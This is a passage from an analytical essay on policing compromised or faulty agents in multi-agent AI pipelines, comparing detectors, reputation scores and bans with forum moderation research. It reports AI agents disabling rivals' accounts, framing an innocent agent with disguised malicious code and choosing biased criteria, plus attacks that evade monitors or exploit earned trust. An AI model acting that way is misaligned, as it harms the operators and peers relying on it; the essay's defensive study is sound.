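Other detectors examine the whole group. The best known, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), represents the group as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each channel between two agents is a line. After every round of discussion, software converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network trained on labelled examples of attacks then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised, taking into account what its neighbours sent it. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing channels of any agent it classifies as risky.

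In tests on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard usually identified attackers with more than 75% accuracy. A version trained on groups of eight agents worked on much larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of agents behaving badly after three rounds from 51% to 12%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku and tampered tools, however, a larger share of agents behaved badly with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it acts only after some agents have been compromised.

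G-Safeguard did much worse when Xu and colleagues retested it against stealthier attacks. In systems whose agents worked in fixed rounds, it caught about 80% of the bad agents and wrongly flagged 20–26% of the good ones. Where agents worked at their own pace, as they increasingly do in practice, it caught 49–55% of the bad agents and wrongly flagged 45–50% of the good ones, which is about as accurate as flagging agents at random.

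Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, AcMAS, which examines a language model's activations, the numbers each layer of its network produces as it writes. AcMAS compares the final layer's activations with the average from runs known to be clean, and flags the agent if the difference exceeds a threshold. It caught 92–95% of bad agents and wrongly flagged 4–7% of good ones, whether or not the agents worked in rounds. Lowering the threshold by a third made it wrongly flag 12% of good agents, while raising it by a third made it miss 15% of bad ones.

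A firm can use AcMAS only on models whose internals it can read, which rules out most models it rents over the internet. Xu and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could escape detection by shifting the activations gradually.

Before a message is delivered, SAIGuard (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how it would affect agents further along and intercepts it if the result strays too far from the pattern of clean runs. In a trial with six agents, an attack through one agent's tool shifted no single agent by more than 3% from its normal state but shifted the system as a whole by 52%, so a detector that examined agents one at a time could easily have missed it. On a test involving poisoned memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hostile messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hostile.

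### Why most flags can be wrong

The 98.4% would not carry over to everyday use, because the test had three attacks for every eight agents. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common bad agents are among those a detector checks.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad agents and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If a large company runs it on 100,000 agents, of which 100 are bad, it flags 95 of the bad agents and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are right, or about 4.5%.

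Now suppose the company investigates 100 pipelines of five agents and knows that one agent in each is bad. The detector again flags 95 of the 100 bad agents, but there are only 400 good ones, so it wrongly flags eight. This time 95 of the 103 flags are right, or about 92%.

The same calculation for the published detectors gives these results, with error rates averaged across the five attack tests for G-Safeguard and AcMAS:

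| Detector | Bad agents caught | Good agents wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, one in 1,000 bad | Flags that are right, one in five bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 92% |
| AcMAS, agents at their own pace | 93% | 6% | 1.5% | 80% |
| Bot-Mod, familiar communities | 67% | 9% | 0.7% | 65% |
| G-Safeguard, fixed rounds | 80% | 23% | 0.3% | 46% |
| G-Safeguard, agents at their own pace | 51% | 48% | 0.1% | 21% |

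In the bottom row, a flag is almost worthless even when one agent in five is bad, since a random pick would be right 20% of the time. SAIGuard would do better than any of these, but most of its flags would also be wrong when hostile messages are rare. If three-eighths of its test messages were hostile, its false positive rate was about 1%. At that rate, with one hostile message in 1,000, roughly 9% of its flags would be right.

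Repeated checks produce more false alarms. An honest agent that goes through 50 independent checks, each with a 2% false positive rate, has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. Running every flagged agent through a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct accusations from 4.5% to 69% in the one-in-1,000 case, provided the two detectors' mistakes are independent. Detectors built on the same model and given the same text will probably share many mistakes, as reviewers built on one model do, which would make the gain much smaller.

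It often takes less work to narrow down the suspects before running a detector. If the payroll calculator fails on the sample salaries, at least one of a handful of agents probably caused it, so a flag against one of them is worth taking seriously. When there is no other sign of trouble, a flag justifies little more than a closer look.

### Malfunction or hostility

Once a moderator has identified the agent at fault, the next step depends on why it went wrong. The firm can repair a malfunctioning agent and carry on. If an attacker caused the errors, the firm also has to change passwords, find out how the attacker got in and check whatever else the agent touched.

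Johnson's rules for a shared knowledge base treat scattered errors as a probable software fault and systematic bias as a sign of hostility. Suppose the payroll researcher's honest mistakes are equally likely to make a tax rate too high or too low. Ten mistakes would then all go the same way only 1 time in 512, so a run like that deserves suspicion. Four mistakes would all go the same way 1 time in 8, which is weak evidence of hostility. The test can't catch an attacker who needs only one or two false entries, because that is too few to show a pattern.

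Bias can also come from an ordinary fault. A research agent that keeps reading last year's table will get every rate wrong in the same direction if all the rates have since gone up. Conversely, an attacker can scatter random errors among the ones that serve the attack so that sabotage looks like carelessness.

Unlike a forum moderator, an operator can run a fresh copy of the suspect agent on the same inputs. If several copies make the same error, the cause is probably in the inputs, such as a planted instruction or an outdated page. If the error disappears when the copy starts with an empty memory, the suspect's stored memories are a likely cause. Neither result proves that anyone meant harm.

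Research on detection has done little to separate attacks from accidental faults. *BRA-Audit* (2026), a proposed method for choosing which agents to check, calls any agent that produces corrupted information "malicious", with or without intent. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures, found that the graph detectors it reviewed target attacks, and that none of their evaluations centred on harmless causes such as stale data. Treating them alike makes sense for stopping harm quickly, but it is less helpful to whoever has to decide what to fix.

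The hostile party may also be the agent's operator. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A spamming agent there may be working as its operator intended. Repairing or retraining it would then be pointless, because the operator could configure another one.

### How honest agents get the blame

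An attacker who can't avoid detection may be able to get another agent blamed instead. One way is to alter a message between two agents so that the honest sender appears to have written something hostile. SAIGuard accounts for this by discarding the altered message and asking the sender to write it again, without isolating the sender. A digital signature on each message would also expose the change.

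Signatures can't clear an honest agent that passes on false information. If an attacker plants a false rate on a web page and the researcher copies it into a note, the note will carry the researcher's valid signature. To trace the error back to the page, the moderator needs provenance, the record of which agent and which inputs produced a piece of content.

Detectors that learn normal behaviour may also be unfair to dissenters. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, the agent holding the decisive fact had to contradict the apparent consensus, which is the kind of unusual behaviour an anomaly detector looks for. If a moderator silenced that agent, the wrong answer would go unchallenged.

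Wikipedia's experience suggests that false accusations do lasting damage to a community. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2013) investigated why the number of active editors had been falling since 2007. Wikipedia had responded to rapid growth with stricter quality control, including software that helped reject bad edits. According to a summary of the findings in Governance Across Borders' *Algorithmic bureaucracy as an explanation for Wikipedia's editor decline* (2013), the share of newcomers worth keeping had not changed since 2006, but their edits were increasingly likely to be undone. Halfaker and colleagues identify these controls as a cause of newcomers leaving.

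Halfaker said newcomers had to dodge an "impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection", as quoted in the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently causing its own decline in participation*. The study relies on the history of one website, where many things changed at once, so it can't isolate the software's effect as an experiment would. Still, it shows how a system that is good at stopping vandals can slowly lose the people it depends on, even when no single rejection looks serious.

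The more immediate effect of isolating a suspected agent is that its work goes undone. In one of the tests by Xu and colleagues, five specialised agents had to combine facts from several documents. The system finished 96% of tasks when AcMAS corrected suspected agents and let them continue, but only 68% when G-Safeguard isolated them. Software agents won't leave because they feel rejected, but if outside firms supply them, their operators may stop contributing, like Wikipedia's newcomers.

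### Language models as moderators

Automated moderators add errors of their own. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) simulated online discussions in which language models played both the participants and the facilitator, a moderator that joins a discussion to improve it rather than only removing bad posts. The facilitators could not choose to stay silent. They intervened even when nothing was wrong, and their frequent interventions derailed discussions, much as frequent interventions do among people.

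The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones may intervene less often. But the result is a warning for anyone who gives an orchestrator a turn to comment after every message, because a program that must always respond will tend to find something to object to. Using a separate rule to decide whether the moderator should speak would avoid leaving that decision to a model that seldom opts to stay silent.

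How often a model intervenes can also change without anyone at the firm changing the model. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) used a collection of about 71,000 Reddit and Moltbook posts, each with a reply that challenged it, to measure how often AI agents declined to respond to the challenge. The rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 28 percentage points across nine communities, but by 50 points in one and 3 in another, so a test in one community would have been a poor guide to the rest.

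In one Reddit community, two set-ups of Claude Opus differed by 25 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the surrounding software and instructions, though the smaller sample makes the figure less certain. Instructions did not fully control the models either. When told to decline every challenge, most models did so at least 99.9% of the time, but Claude declined 93.5% of the time and Llama 94.2%.

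These numbers show that a moderator's error rates depend on its model version, instructions and supporting program. If a supplier updates the model behind the payroll orchestrator, the firm should measure the orchestrator's false positives again before trusting its flags. The numbers are not error rates for an orchestrator, because deciding whether to answer a challenge on a forum differs from deciding whether an agent is compromised.

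### An orchestrator or its peers

The simplest arrangement gives only the orchestrator the power to act against other agents. The orchestrator usually sees the most traffic, and having one agent in charge prevents contradictory orders. But it is also the most valuable target in the pipeline, and an attacker who takes it over can use its power to remove the reviewer first.

Letting the agents police each other avoids relying on one of them, but it can go badly even when none is compromised. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. They worked on a shared machine for four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model.

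The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs. Some framed an innocent agent by disguising malicious code as its work, although no outside attacker had suggested this. Every agent was doing what its user had asked, so the hostility that each detected began as a false positive. They had enough access to act on that mistake immediately by locking one another out.

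Newer models handled the conflict better and were more willing to negotiate, but they were not impartial. Of the runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between their programming languages. In one of these, the agent using Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust.

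Peers may also fail to act when they should. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that bad behaviour caused by a situation may be correlated across copies of a model. If the situation that made one agent misbehave has had the same effect on its peers, none of them will object.

A reasonable compromise is to separate reporting from enforcement. Any agent could report another, and the orchestrator could briefly pause a suspect, but only a person or a program outside the pipeline could permanently remove one. A compromised agent could still make false reports, and a compromised orchestrator could pause the wrong agent, but neither could permanently disable another agent, such as a reviewer, by itself.

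### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia has governed bots for many years, and it relies mainly on people to stop them. In *Bots/Requests for approval/Antimalbot* (2007), an editor asked permission to run a bot that would block malfunctioning bots, and the first person to reply asked whether the request was serious.

Wikipedia's bot policy requires prior approval. A bot's operator must describe each task precisely, and a group of experienced editors usually authorises a short trial under supervision. Each bot needs its own account, which must name the operator. The operator is responsible for repairing any damage the bot does. Any administrator may immediately block an account that runs automated tasks without approval.

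Bots with administrators' powers, which can include blocking other users, face tighter rules. Only administrators may operate them, and the policy calls for shutting a bot down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. Nobody has to work out whether the bot is faulty or hostile before stopping it, so that difficult diagnosis can be made after the damage has ended. An orchestrator that can suspend agents is in much the same position as these bots.

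The policy also generally forbids unsupervised bots from making edits that depend on context, such as spelling corrections, because their operators cannot anticipate every mistake. It makes an exception for bots that undo vandalism if the community has accepted their false positive rate. The payroll firm could similarly decide in advance how many good notes it will tolerate holding up by mistake each month.

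Trials limit the damage from faults that appear early. In *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), an editor complained of waking up to find that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. Another replied that trials usually stop at 50 or 100 edits. But a trial can't reveal whether an attacker will later hijack the agent, and approval based on one model version may mean little after an update. A firm that copied Wikipedia's approach would have to repeat the trial and approval for each new version.

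The rule about responsible operators is the hardest to copy outside a single firm. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that agents from different organisations may have no common system for verifying identities, auditing actions or assigning responsibility. If the payroll firm buys its tax research from an outside agent, it may be able to show which agent sent the false rate but not know whom to contact about it.

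## Ignoring a disruptive participant or giving it less weight

Members of online communities have long advised one another not to feed the trolls. The theory is that a troll posts provocative messages to get a reaction and will leave if nobody reacts. Ignoring someone is a mild form of deterrence, because it withholds a reward instead of imposing a penalty, and members can do it without a moderator's powers. But it can work only if the offender wants attention from the other members and nearly all of them withhold it, since one angry reply may be enough of a reward.

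### What silence does to the offender

Some evidence suggests that disapproval backfires. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) examined 42 million comments and about 140 million votes on four news sites. It paired commenters whose posts were equally good, judging by the text alone, but had received very different votes. Commenters whose posts were poorly received wrote worse ones afterwards and posted 30% more often than before. Those whose posts were well received posted 20% more often, and those who got no feedback posted 15% less often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad behaviour may therefore work better than voting it down.

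Few of these commenters were trolls, though. The researchers counted a post as badly received if its share of upvotes fell in the lowest quarter for the site, and on Breitbart that quarter included posts with 95% upvotes, so the result is mostly about how ordinary people respond to disapproval. It also suggests a drawback to silence, because the commenters who got no feedback were the most likely to leave, and a community wants to keep most of its commenters.

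*Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015), a later study by the same three researchers, compared users whom moderators eventually banned with equally active users who kept their accounts. The banned users had received more replies and written more posts in each thread they joined. This fits the theory that trolls fish for reactions, but inflammatory posts attract replies whatever their author wants, and the study does not show that the replies kept anyone posting. It does add to the evidence against harsh treatment. Among users whose first five posts were of similar quality, those who had at least four of them deleted went on to write worse posts than those who had one or none deleted.

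Ignoring a disruptive participant can also be worse than replying. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people whose first post in a Reddit hate forum contained hate speech. They matched newcomers in 16,513 groups of three across 104 forums. In each group, one newcomer received counterspeech (a reply opposing the hate), one received another kind of reply, and one received no reply. Counterspeech reduced the chance that a newcomer would post in another thread of the forum by 2.0 percentage points, while a reply containing hate speech raised it by 3.1 points.

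These effects are small, and Hickey and colleagues cannot tell whether the people who stopped posting changed their minds or just moved elsewhere. Still, the study shows where the advice to ignore trolls fails. The newcomers could get approval from other forum members, so if opponents had kept quiet, only encouraging replies would have remained.

### What silence does to everyone else

An unanswered post stays where other people can read it, and it can affect how they behave. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* describes a 2017 experiment in which participants did a task that put them in a good or bad mood, then joined a news article discussion that began with either harmless or troll-like comments. Both the bad mood and the troll-like comments made people more likely to write troll-like comments themselves.

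Replying to a troll also affects bystanders. Counterspeech in the hate forums was 88% more toxic than replies that were neither hateful nor opposed to hate, and the more toxic a reply was, the more likely it was to draw a toxic response. On the news sites, people whose posts were poorly received were more likely to downvote other people's comments the following week. Ignoring a troll avoids starting a quarrel but lets the troll's post set the tone of the discussion.

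In a pipeline, silence may even count as approval. Under Johnson's rules for a shared knowledge base, most new entries would be accepted automatically if no agent objected within a few hours. An agent that noticed a false entry and ignored it, as forum users are often advised to ignore trolls, would help the entry get accepted.

### Telling an agent to disregard a message

A hijacked research agent in a payroll pipeline sends false tax rates whether or not the coding agent replies. It isn't seeking attention, so ignoring it doesn't deter it. Ignoring it is useful only as containment, and only if it keeps the false rates from affecting the coding agent's work.

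Agents are not naturally good at ignoring a participant. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) points out that language models treat every input as part of the context without checking whether it is reliable. If the orchestrator tells the coder to disregard the researcher's notes, the notes are still in the coder's context. A model computes an internal representation of each word as it reads, and a later instruction does not erase those representations, so everything the model writes afterwards can still draw on them.

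Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first assumes that the man hunted the deer and has to drop that reading on reaching "ran". The abandoned reading still influenced which sentence structures the models favoured next, about three quarters as strongly as a sentence in which that reading was correct. Ding also gave models plain statements and then corrected them. In eight of nine models, the old value still influenced later predictions, though such an influence will not always change the final answer.

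Models can also disregard too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open models to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. In half the cases, the priority candidate also had the highest score, so withdrawing the priority should not have changed the choice. The models all chose correctly at first, but after the withdrawal they kept the right candidate only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal called for a different choice, they made it 93.1% of the time. They seem to have abandoned a conclusion when one reason for it was withdrawn, even if another reason still supported it.

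If the researcher's note and an official notice both give a tax rate of 20%, a coder that behaved like these models might abandon the correct rate when told to "disregard the researcher". Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%, but across four tasks an instruction to review the remaining evidence added only about three percentage points. Training on the specific task helped far more, though little of the gain carried over to other tasks. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better.

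Other experiments suggest that the leftover influence is often slight. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept never named it, but their text was still very slightly closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that left the concept out. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found a more persistent effect. The wording of a tool's description changed models' reports of how aversive their situation was, and an instruction to treat that wording as cosmetic failed to remove the effect in two of four models.

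How much a message affects a model depends on what the message is about. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that relevant information generally shifted models' choices more than twice as much as irrelevant text of the same form, though the irrelevant text could still have a significant effect. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell as distracting material became more similar to the question. This is a problem for pipelines because a false note about tax rates closely resembles the information the coder is looking for.

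An operator also cannot rely on asking the agent whether it ignored something. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a way to find words whose removal changes a model's output even though the model predicts that it would not. A better test, based on the same idea, is for the payroll firm to run a copy of the coder without the suspect note and compare the results.

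### Hostile commands and false facts

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it in order to take over the agent's behaviour. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, they never succeeded.

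Performance can vary a lot between settings. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

These tests measure whether a model obeys an attacker. A false tax rate contains no command, so a coder that resists every prompt injection could still put the wrong number on the website. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), for example, one malicious agent joined a group discussion of a news story and argued from invented facts, while the honest agents each held part of the true account. The invented facts appeared in 58.9% of the group's final outputs.

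Every agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model but identified all of the lies when it had the complete article. No honest agent had the full article during the discussion. After three rounds, the group retained 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% when the malicious agent was absent.

### Removing the message before the agent reads it

Text that never reaches a model cannot influence it. An orchestrator that routes messages can withhold the researcher's notes from the coder, much as a forum's mute button hides one member's posts from another. The coder then works from the official notice alone and never forms a conclusion from the notes that it would have to abandon. Where the operator has the choice, withholding the notes is clearly better than telling the coder to disregard them.

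However, deleting a message is less effective once later messages have drawn on it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user gave a location in the first message. The model could see only the last five messages at any time, yet its eighth message still contained information about the location because it drew on the fourth, which had drawn on the first. Similarly, if the coder has already copied the false rate into a comment, deleting the researcher's note does not remove the rate from the comment, and the orchestrator needs provenance records to find where it went.

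In a network without an orchestrator, each agent can decide for itself which messages to ignore. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called Self-Anchored Consensus. The agents repeatedly exchange answers, and each one filters out those it judges unreliable before refining its own. The method suppressed the influence of faulty agents on maths and commonsense questions where earlier methods deteriorated badly. Its guarantee holds only if the honest agents have enough connections to one another that faulty neighbours cannot cut them off.

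An agent has to read a message to judge it, so the message can still influence the agent. A firm can reduce this risk by having a separate model judge messages and return only a verdict, so that the agent doing the work never sees the rejected text. The separate model can still reject harmless messages, which again puts honest dissenters at risk.

### Scores based on an agent's record

Giving a doubtful agent less weight is a compromise between believing it and removing it. One common method is the Beta reputation score, which Johnson uses. Each agent has two numbers, α for good outcomes and β for bad ones, and both start at 1. The score is

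r = α ÷ (α + β)

A new agent therefore scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Each good outcome adds 1 to α and each bad outcome adds 1 to β. After one good outcome, the score rises to 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. An agent with 19 good outcomes and 9 bad ones also scores 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67, but its next outcome will change its score much less because the score is based on far more evidence.

Old evidence should count for less, so Johnson shrinks α and β by the same proportion as time passes. An inactive agent's score stays the same but becomes easier to change. For example, an agent with α = 19 and β = 3 scores 0.86, and one failure would lower that to 0.83. At the rate in Johnson's simulation, 100 idle rounds would reduce α and β to about 7.0 and 1.1, and one failure would then lower the score to 0.77.

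In a weighted vote, each approval counts as plus the voter's weight and each rejection as minus it. Johnson's full formula for the weight also takes account of how much other trusted agents trust the voter, and it sets upper and lower limits. The example below uses the score alone. Five reviewers are voting on a new tax rate:

| Reviewer | Past successes | Past failures | Score | Vote | Contribution |
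|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 1 | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 | Reject | −0.9 |
| B | 15 | 3 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 | Reject | −0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | Approve | +0.5 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 | Approve | +0.4 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 | Approve | +0.3 |

A simple majority would approve the rate by three votes to two. But the rate fails under weighted voting because its total is −0.5, and Johnson's simulation rejected any total at or below −0.3.

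In the table, Reviewer C has done nothing and still outranks D and E, so an agent with a bad record could gain influence by returning under a new name. Johnson prevents this by giving newcomers a fixed minimum weight and not letting them review. An attacker who can create thousands of agents could still outvote the honest ones, even at minimum weight.

Software should do the weighting outside the model. Telling the coder that a source is "30% reliable" leaves the source's message in the coder's context, so it has the same problems as telling the coder to disregard the message. Weighting also requires several opinions on the same question. The payroll pipeline has only one researcher, and the coder must either use the tax rate it receives or reject it.

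It can also be hard to tell what counts as a good outcome. The payroll firm could check rates against its sample salaries, but many judgements have no such test. Votes from other agents are a poor substitute if agents rarely express disapproval, and agents on Moltbook hardly ever downvote. Johnson's simulation mostly counts a vote as good if it matches the group's final decision. This rewards agreement, so a reviewer who is right when everyone else is wrong loses influence, at least until a successful challenge overturns the decision and penalises those who approved it.

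### Johnson's test of weighted votes

*Deliberative Curation* tested these rules on 100 simulated agents, which decided which of 1,000 entries to accept into a knowledge base. Half the entries were good and the rest were mediocre or bad. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% malicious. The others included lazy agents that approved everything and "sycophants" that copied the voter with the best reputation. In the stress scenario, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. The table gives the precision of each arrangement (the share of accepted entries that were good), averaged over 30 runs.

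| Arrangement | Moderate scenario | Stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full protocol with votes visible | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points in the moderate scenario and 6.9 under stress, so they helped more when honest agents were scarcer. The most useful part of the protocol was a much simpler measure, hiding each vote until voting closed, which added 8.2 points in one scenario and 8.6 in the other. With votes visible, the protocol did worse than an ordinary majority vote because the sycophants could see whom to copy. This agrees with the earlier example of five reviewers, in which a saboteur did more damage by persuading a colleague than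 by voting. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The agents were archetypes following fixed rules, not language models, and Johnson programmed a tenth of them to copy the leading voter whenever they could. Hiding votes was bound to help in such a population. Real models do defer to their peers, so the direction of the effect is believable, but its size depends on the assumed share of copiers. No agent misbehaved enough to trigger the protocol's sanctions, so switching the sanctions off changed nothing.

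Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate corrections to posts. When a note had only 5–15 ratings, weighted voting matched the real outcome slightly more often than a majority vote did (99.5% vs. 98.0%). With more than 200 ratings, it matched less often (95.0% vs. 98.2%). The raters were people, but the pattern suggests weights are most useful in small groups, and pipelines usually have only a few reviewers.

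### Agents that behave well until it matters

A reputation score predicts that an agent will keep behaving as it has before, and an attacker can exploit that prediction. Suppose the payroll researcher has filed 98 correct notes, giving it α = 99, β = 1 and a score of 0.99. If it then files a false tax rate, its score falls only to 99 ÷ 101 = 0.98. It would have to file 98 false notes in total before its score fell to a newcomer's 0.5. Even if old evidence faded at Johnson's rate every round, an agent with a very long and spotless record would still need about 70 failures in a row to fall to 0.5.

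The firm could penalize failures more heavily. If each one added 20 to β, the first false note would lower the researcher's score from 0.99 to 0.83. But an honest agent that was right 95% of the time would then settle at about 0.49, slightly below an agent with no record. A penalty heavy enough to stop a patient attacker quickly also discounts honest agents that make ordinary mistakes.

Johnson's simulation included agents that built up trust and then abused it. They made up 5% of the population in the moderate scenario and 10% under stress. However, the results cover all the agents together and do not separate out the damage the abusive agents did.

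An attacker who hijacks the researcher takes over its score of 0.99 along with its access, and so does not have to earn a reputation first. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), which trains agents to judge their peers by past reliability, warns against relying too heavily on peers that later fail or come under an attacker's control. A record can also become misleading without an attack, for example when a supplier replaces the model that earned it.

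A good score is therefore a reasonable basis for checking an agent's routine work less often, but not for skipping a check where one false entry would do serious harm, such as the payroll firm's check of sample salaries.

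## Warnings, suspensions and bans

Lowering an agent's weight does not stop it from sending messages. Moderators who want a member to stop usually turn to penalties, which most communities escalate from a warning for a first offence to a temporary block for a second and a permanent ban for persistent offenders.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom gave the classic reasons for starting with light penalties. She studied communities that run their own fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and found that the ones that lasted tended to use graduated sanctions, which begin small and grow with the number and seriousness of the offences. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed, and it reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. It also allows for mistakes and emergencies. A farmer who takes water out of turn to save a dying crop may resent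 a heavy fine and stop cooperating.

In a pipeline, the detector often makes the mistake. Suppose the payroll firm checks every note from its researcher agent with a detector that flags 95% of false notes and 2% of good ones, and that its errors are independent. If one flag meant a ban, an honest researcher would have an 87% chance of removal within 100 notes. If the ban came at the third flag, the chance would fall to 32%, but a researcher filing only false notes would file about three before its ban instead of about one. If the first two flags bring only warnings, the coder agent may act on those extra notes, so even a warning needs to come with some containment.

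### Temporary blocks on Wikipedia

A Wikipedia administrator can block an editor from changing anything except their own discussion page. The administrator has to give a reason and a duration, and the editor can appeal. Half of temporary blocks last a day or less. A block contains the editor completely while it lasts, but its official purpose is to deter the editor from reoffending.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 editors for six months after their first block. All had been active for at least a month and were blocked for personal attacks, harassment, repeatedly undoing other people's edits, or other disruptive editing. Administrators blocked 38.5% of them again within six months, and 15.4% within a week. About 30% stopped taking part in discussions within six months, and a third of those stopped during the block.

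We can't tell from these figures how well blocks deter, because the study had no comparable group of offenders who were not blocked. Comparing long blocks with short ones is more informative. Longer blocks drove more editors away but did not reduce reoffending. Editors who thought their block was unfair reoffended more often, and those who apologised reoffended less often. Reoffending was also far rarer when an administrator shortened the block after an appeal. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil conclude that a block's effect depends more on whether the editor finds it appropriate than on its severity. That may be right, but administrators presumably shorten blocks for people who already seem likely to behave, which could also explain why those editors reoffended less.

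The study also complicates Grimmelmann's point that exclusion threatens only members who have invested in their identity. The most involved editors were the least likely to leave during a block, but they were more likely to reoffend soon after it. A day without editing may be too small a loss to worry them.

### Closing hateful forums on Reddit

Much of the evidence on bans comes from Reddit, where users create and run their own forums. In June 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with about 150,000 subscribers that existed to mock fat people. It also closed a smaller racist forum that summer. The members kept their accounts and could post elsewhere on the site.

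*You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) compared members of the two forums with other Reddit users who posted in related forums. The study matched each member with a user whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts.

| Group | Stopped posting | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|
| Members of r/fatpeoplehate | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matches | 10.5% | 11.2% |
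| Members of the racist forum | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matches | 15.7% | 13.4% |

Members who stayed kept posting about as often as their matches, but used far fewer hateful words. The difference between how often members and matches used those words shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Many members became more active in other forums, where hate speech did not rise significantly.

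Some of the drop is probably due to containment rather than deterrence. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted words in users' posts across all of Reddit, so closing the forums removed the places where those words were most common. Their main lists contained only 18 and 23 words, drawn from the forums' own vocabulary, so users may have stopped using the slang but kept the same attitudes.

In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums in what became known as the Great Ban. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed about 16,500 regular members of the 15 most popular of these forums for seven months before and after the ban. They looked only at what members wrote outside the closed forums, because the closed forums had no later comments to compare. After the ban, 15.6% of the members never commented on Reddit again, and in 14 of the 15 forums those who left had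 been more toxic than those who stayed. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic.

Warnings can provoke the same mixed response. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which Twitter prompted users who were about to post something toxic. The prompts reduced toxic posts overall, but a small minority of users rewrote their posts to be worse.

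The 15.6% probably overstates how many people the Great Ban drove away. The study had no matched comparison group, and some members of any group chosen for being active will leave within seven months. In the 2015 study, between 10% and 16% of the matched users stopped posting even though nobody had closed their forum. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) found that the users affected in 2020 became more active, and that their comments outside the closed forums contained 20% fewer instances of hate speech.

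I would not try to average the 6.6%, 20% and 80–90% reductions, because they come from different measures of bad behaviour.

### Moving elsewhere and coming back

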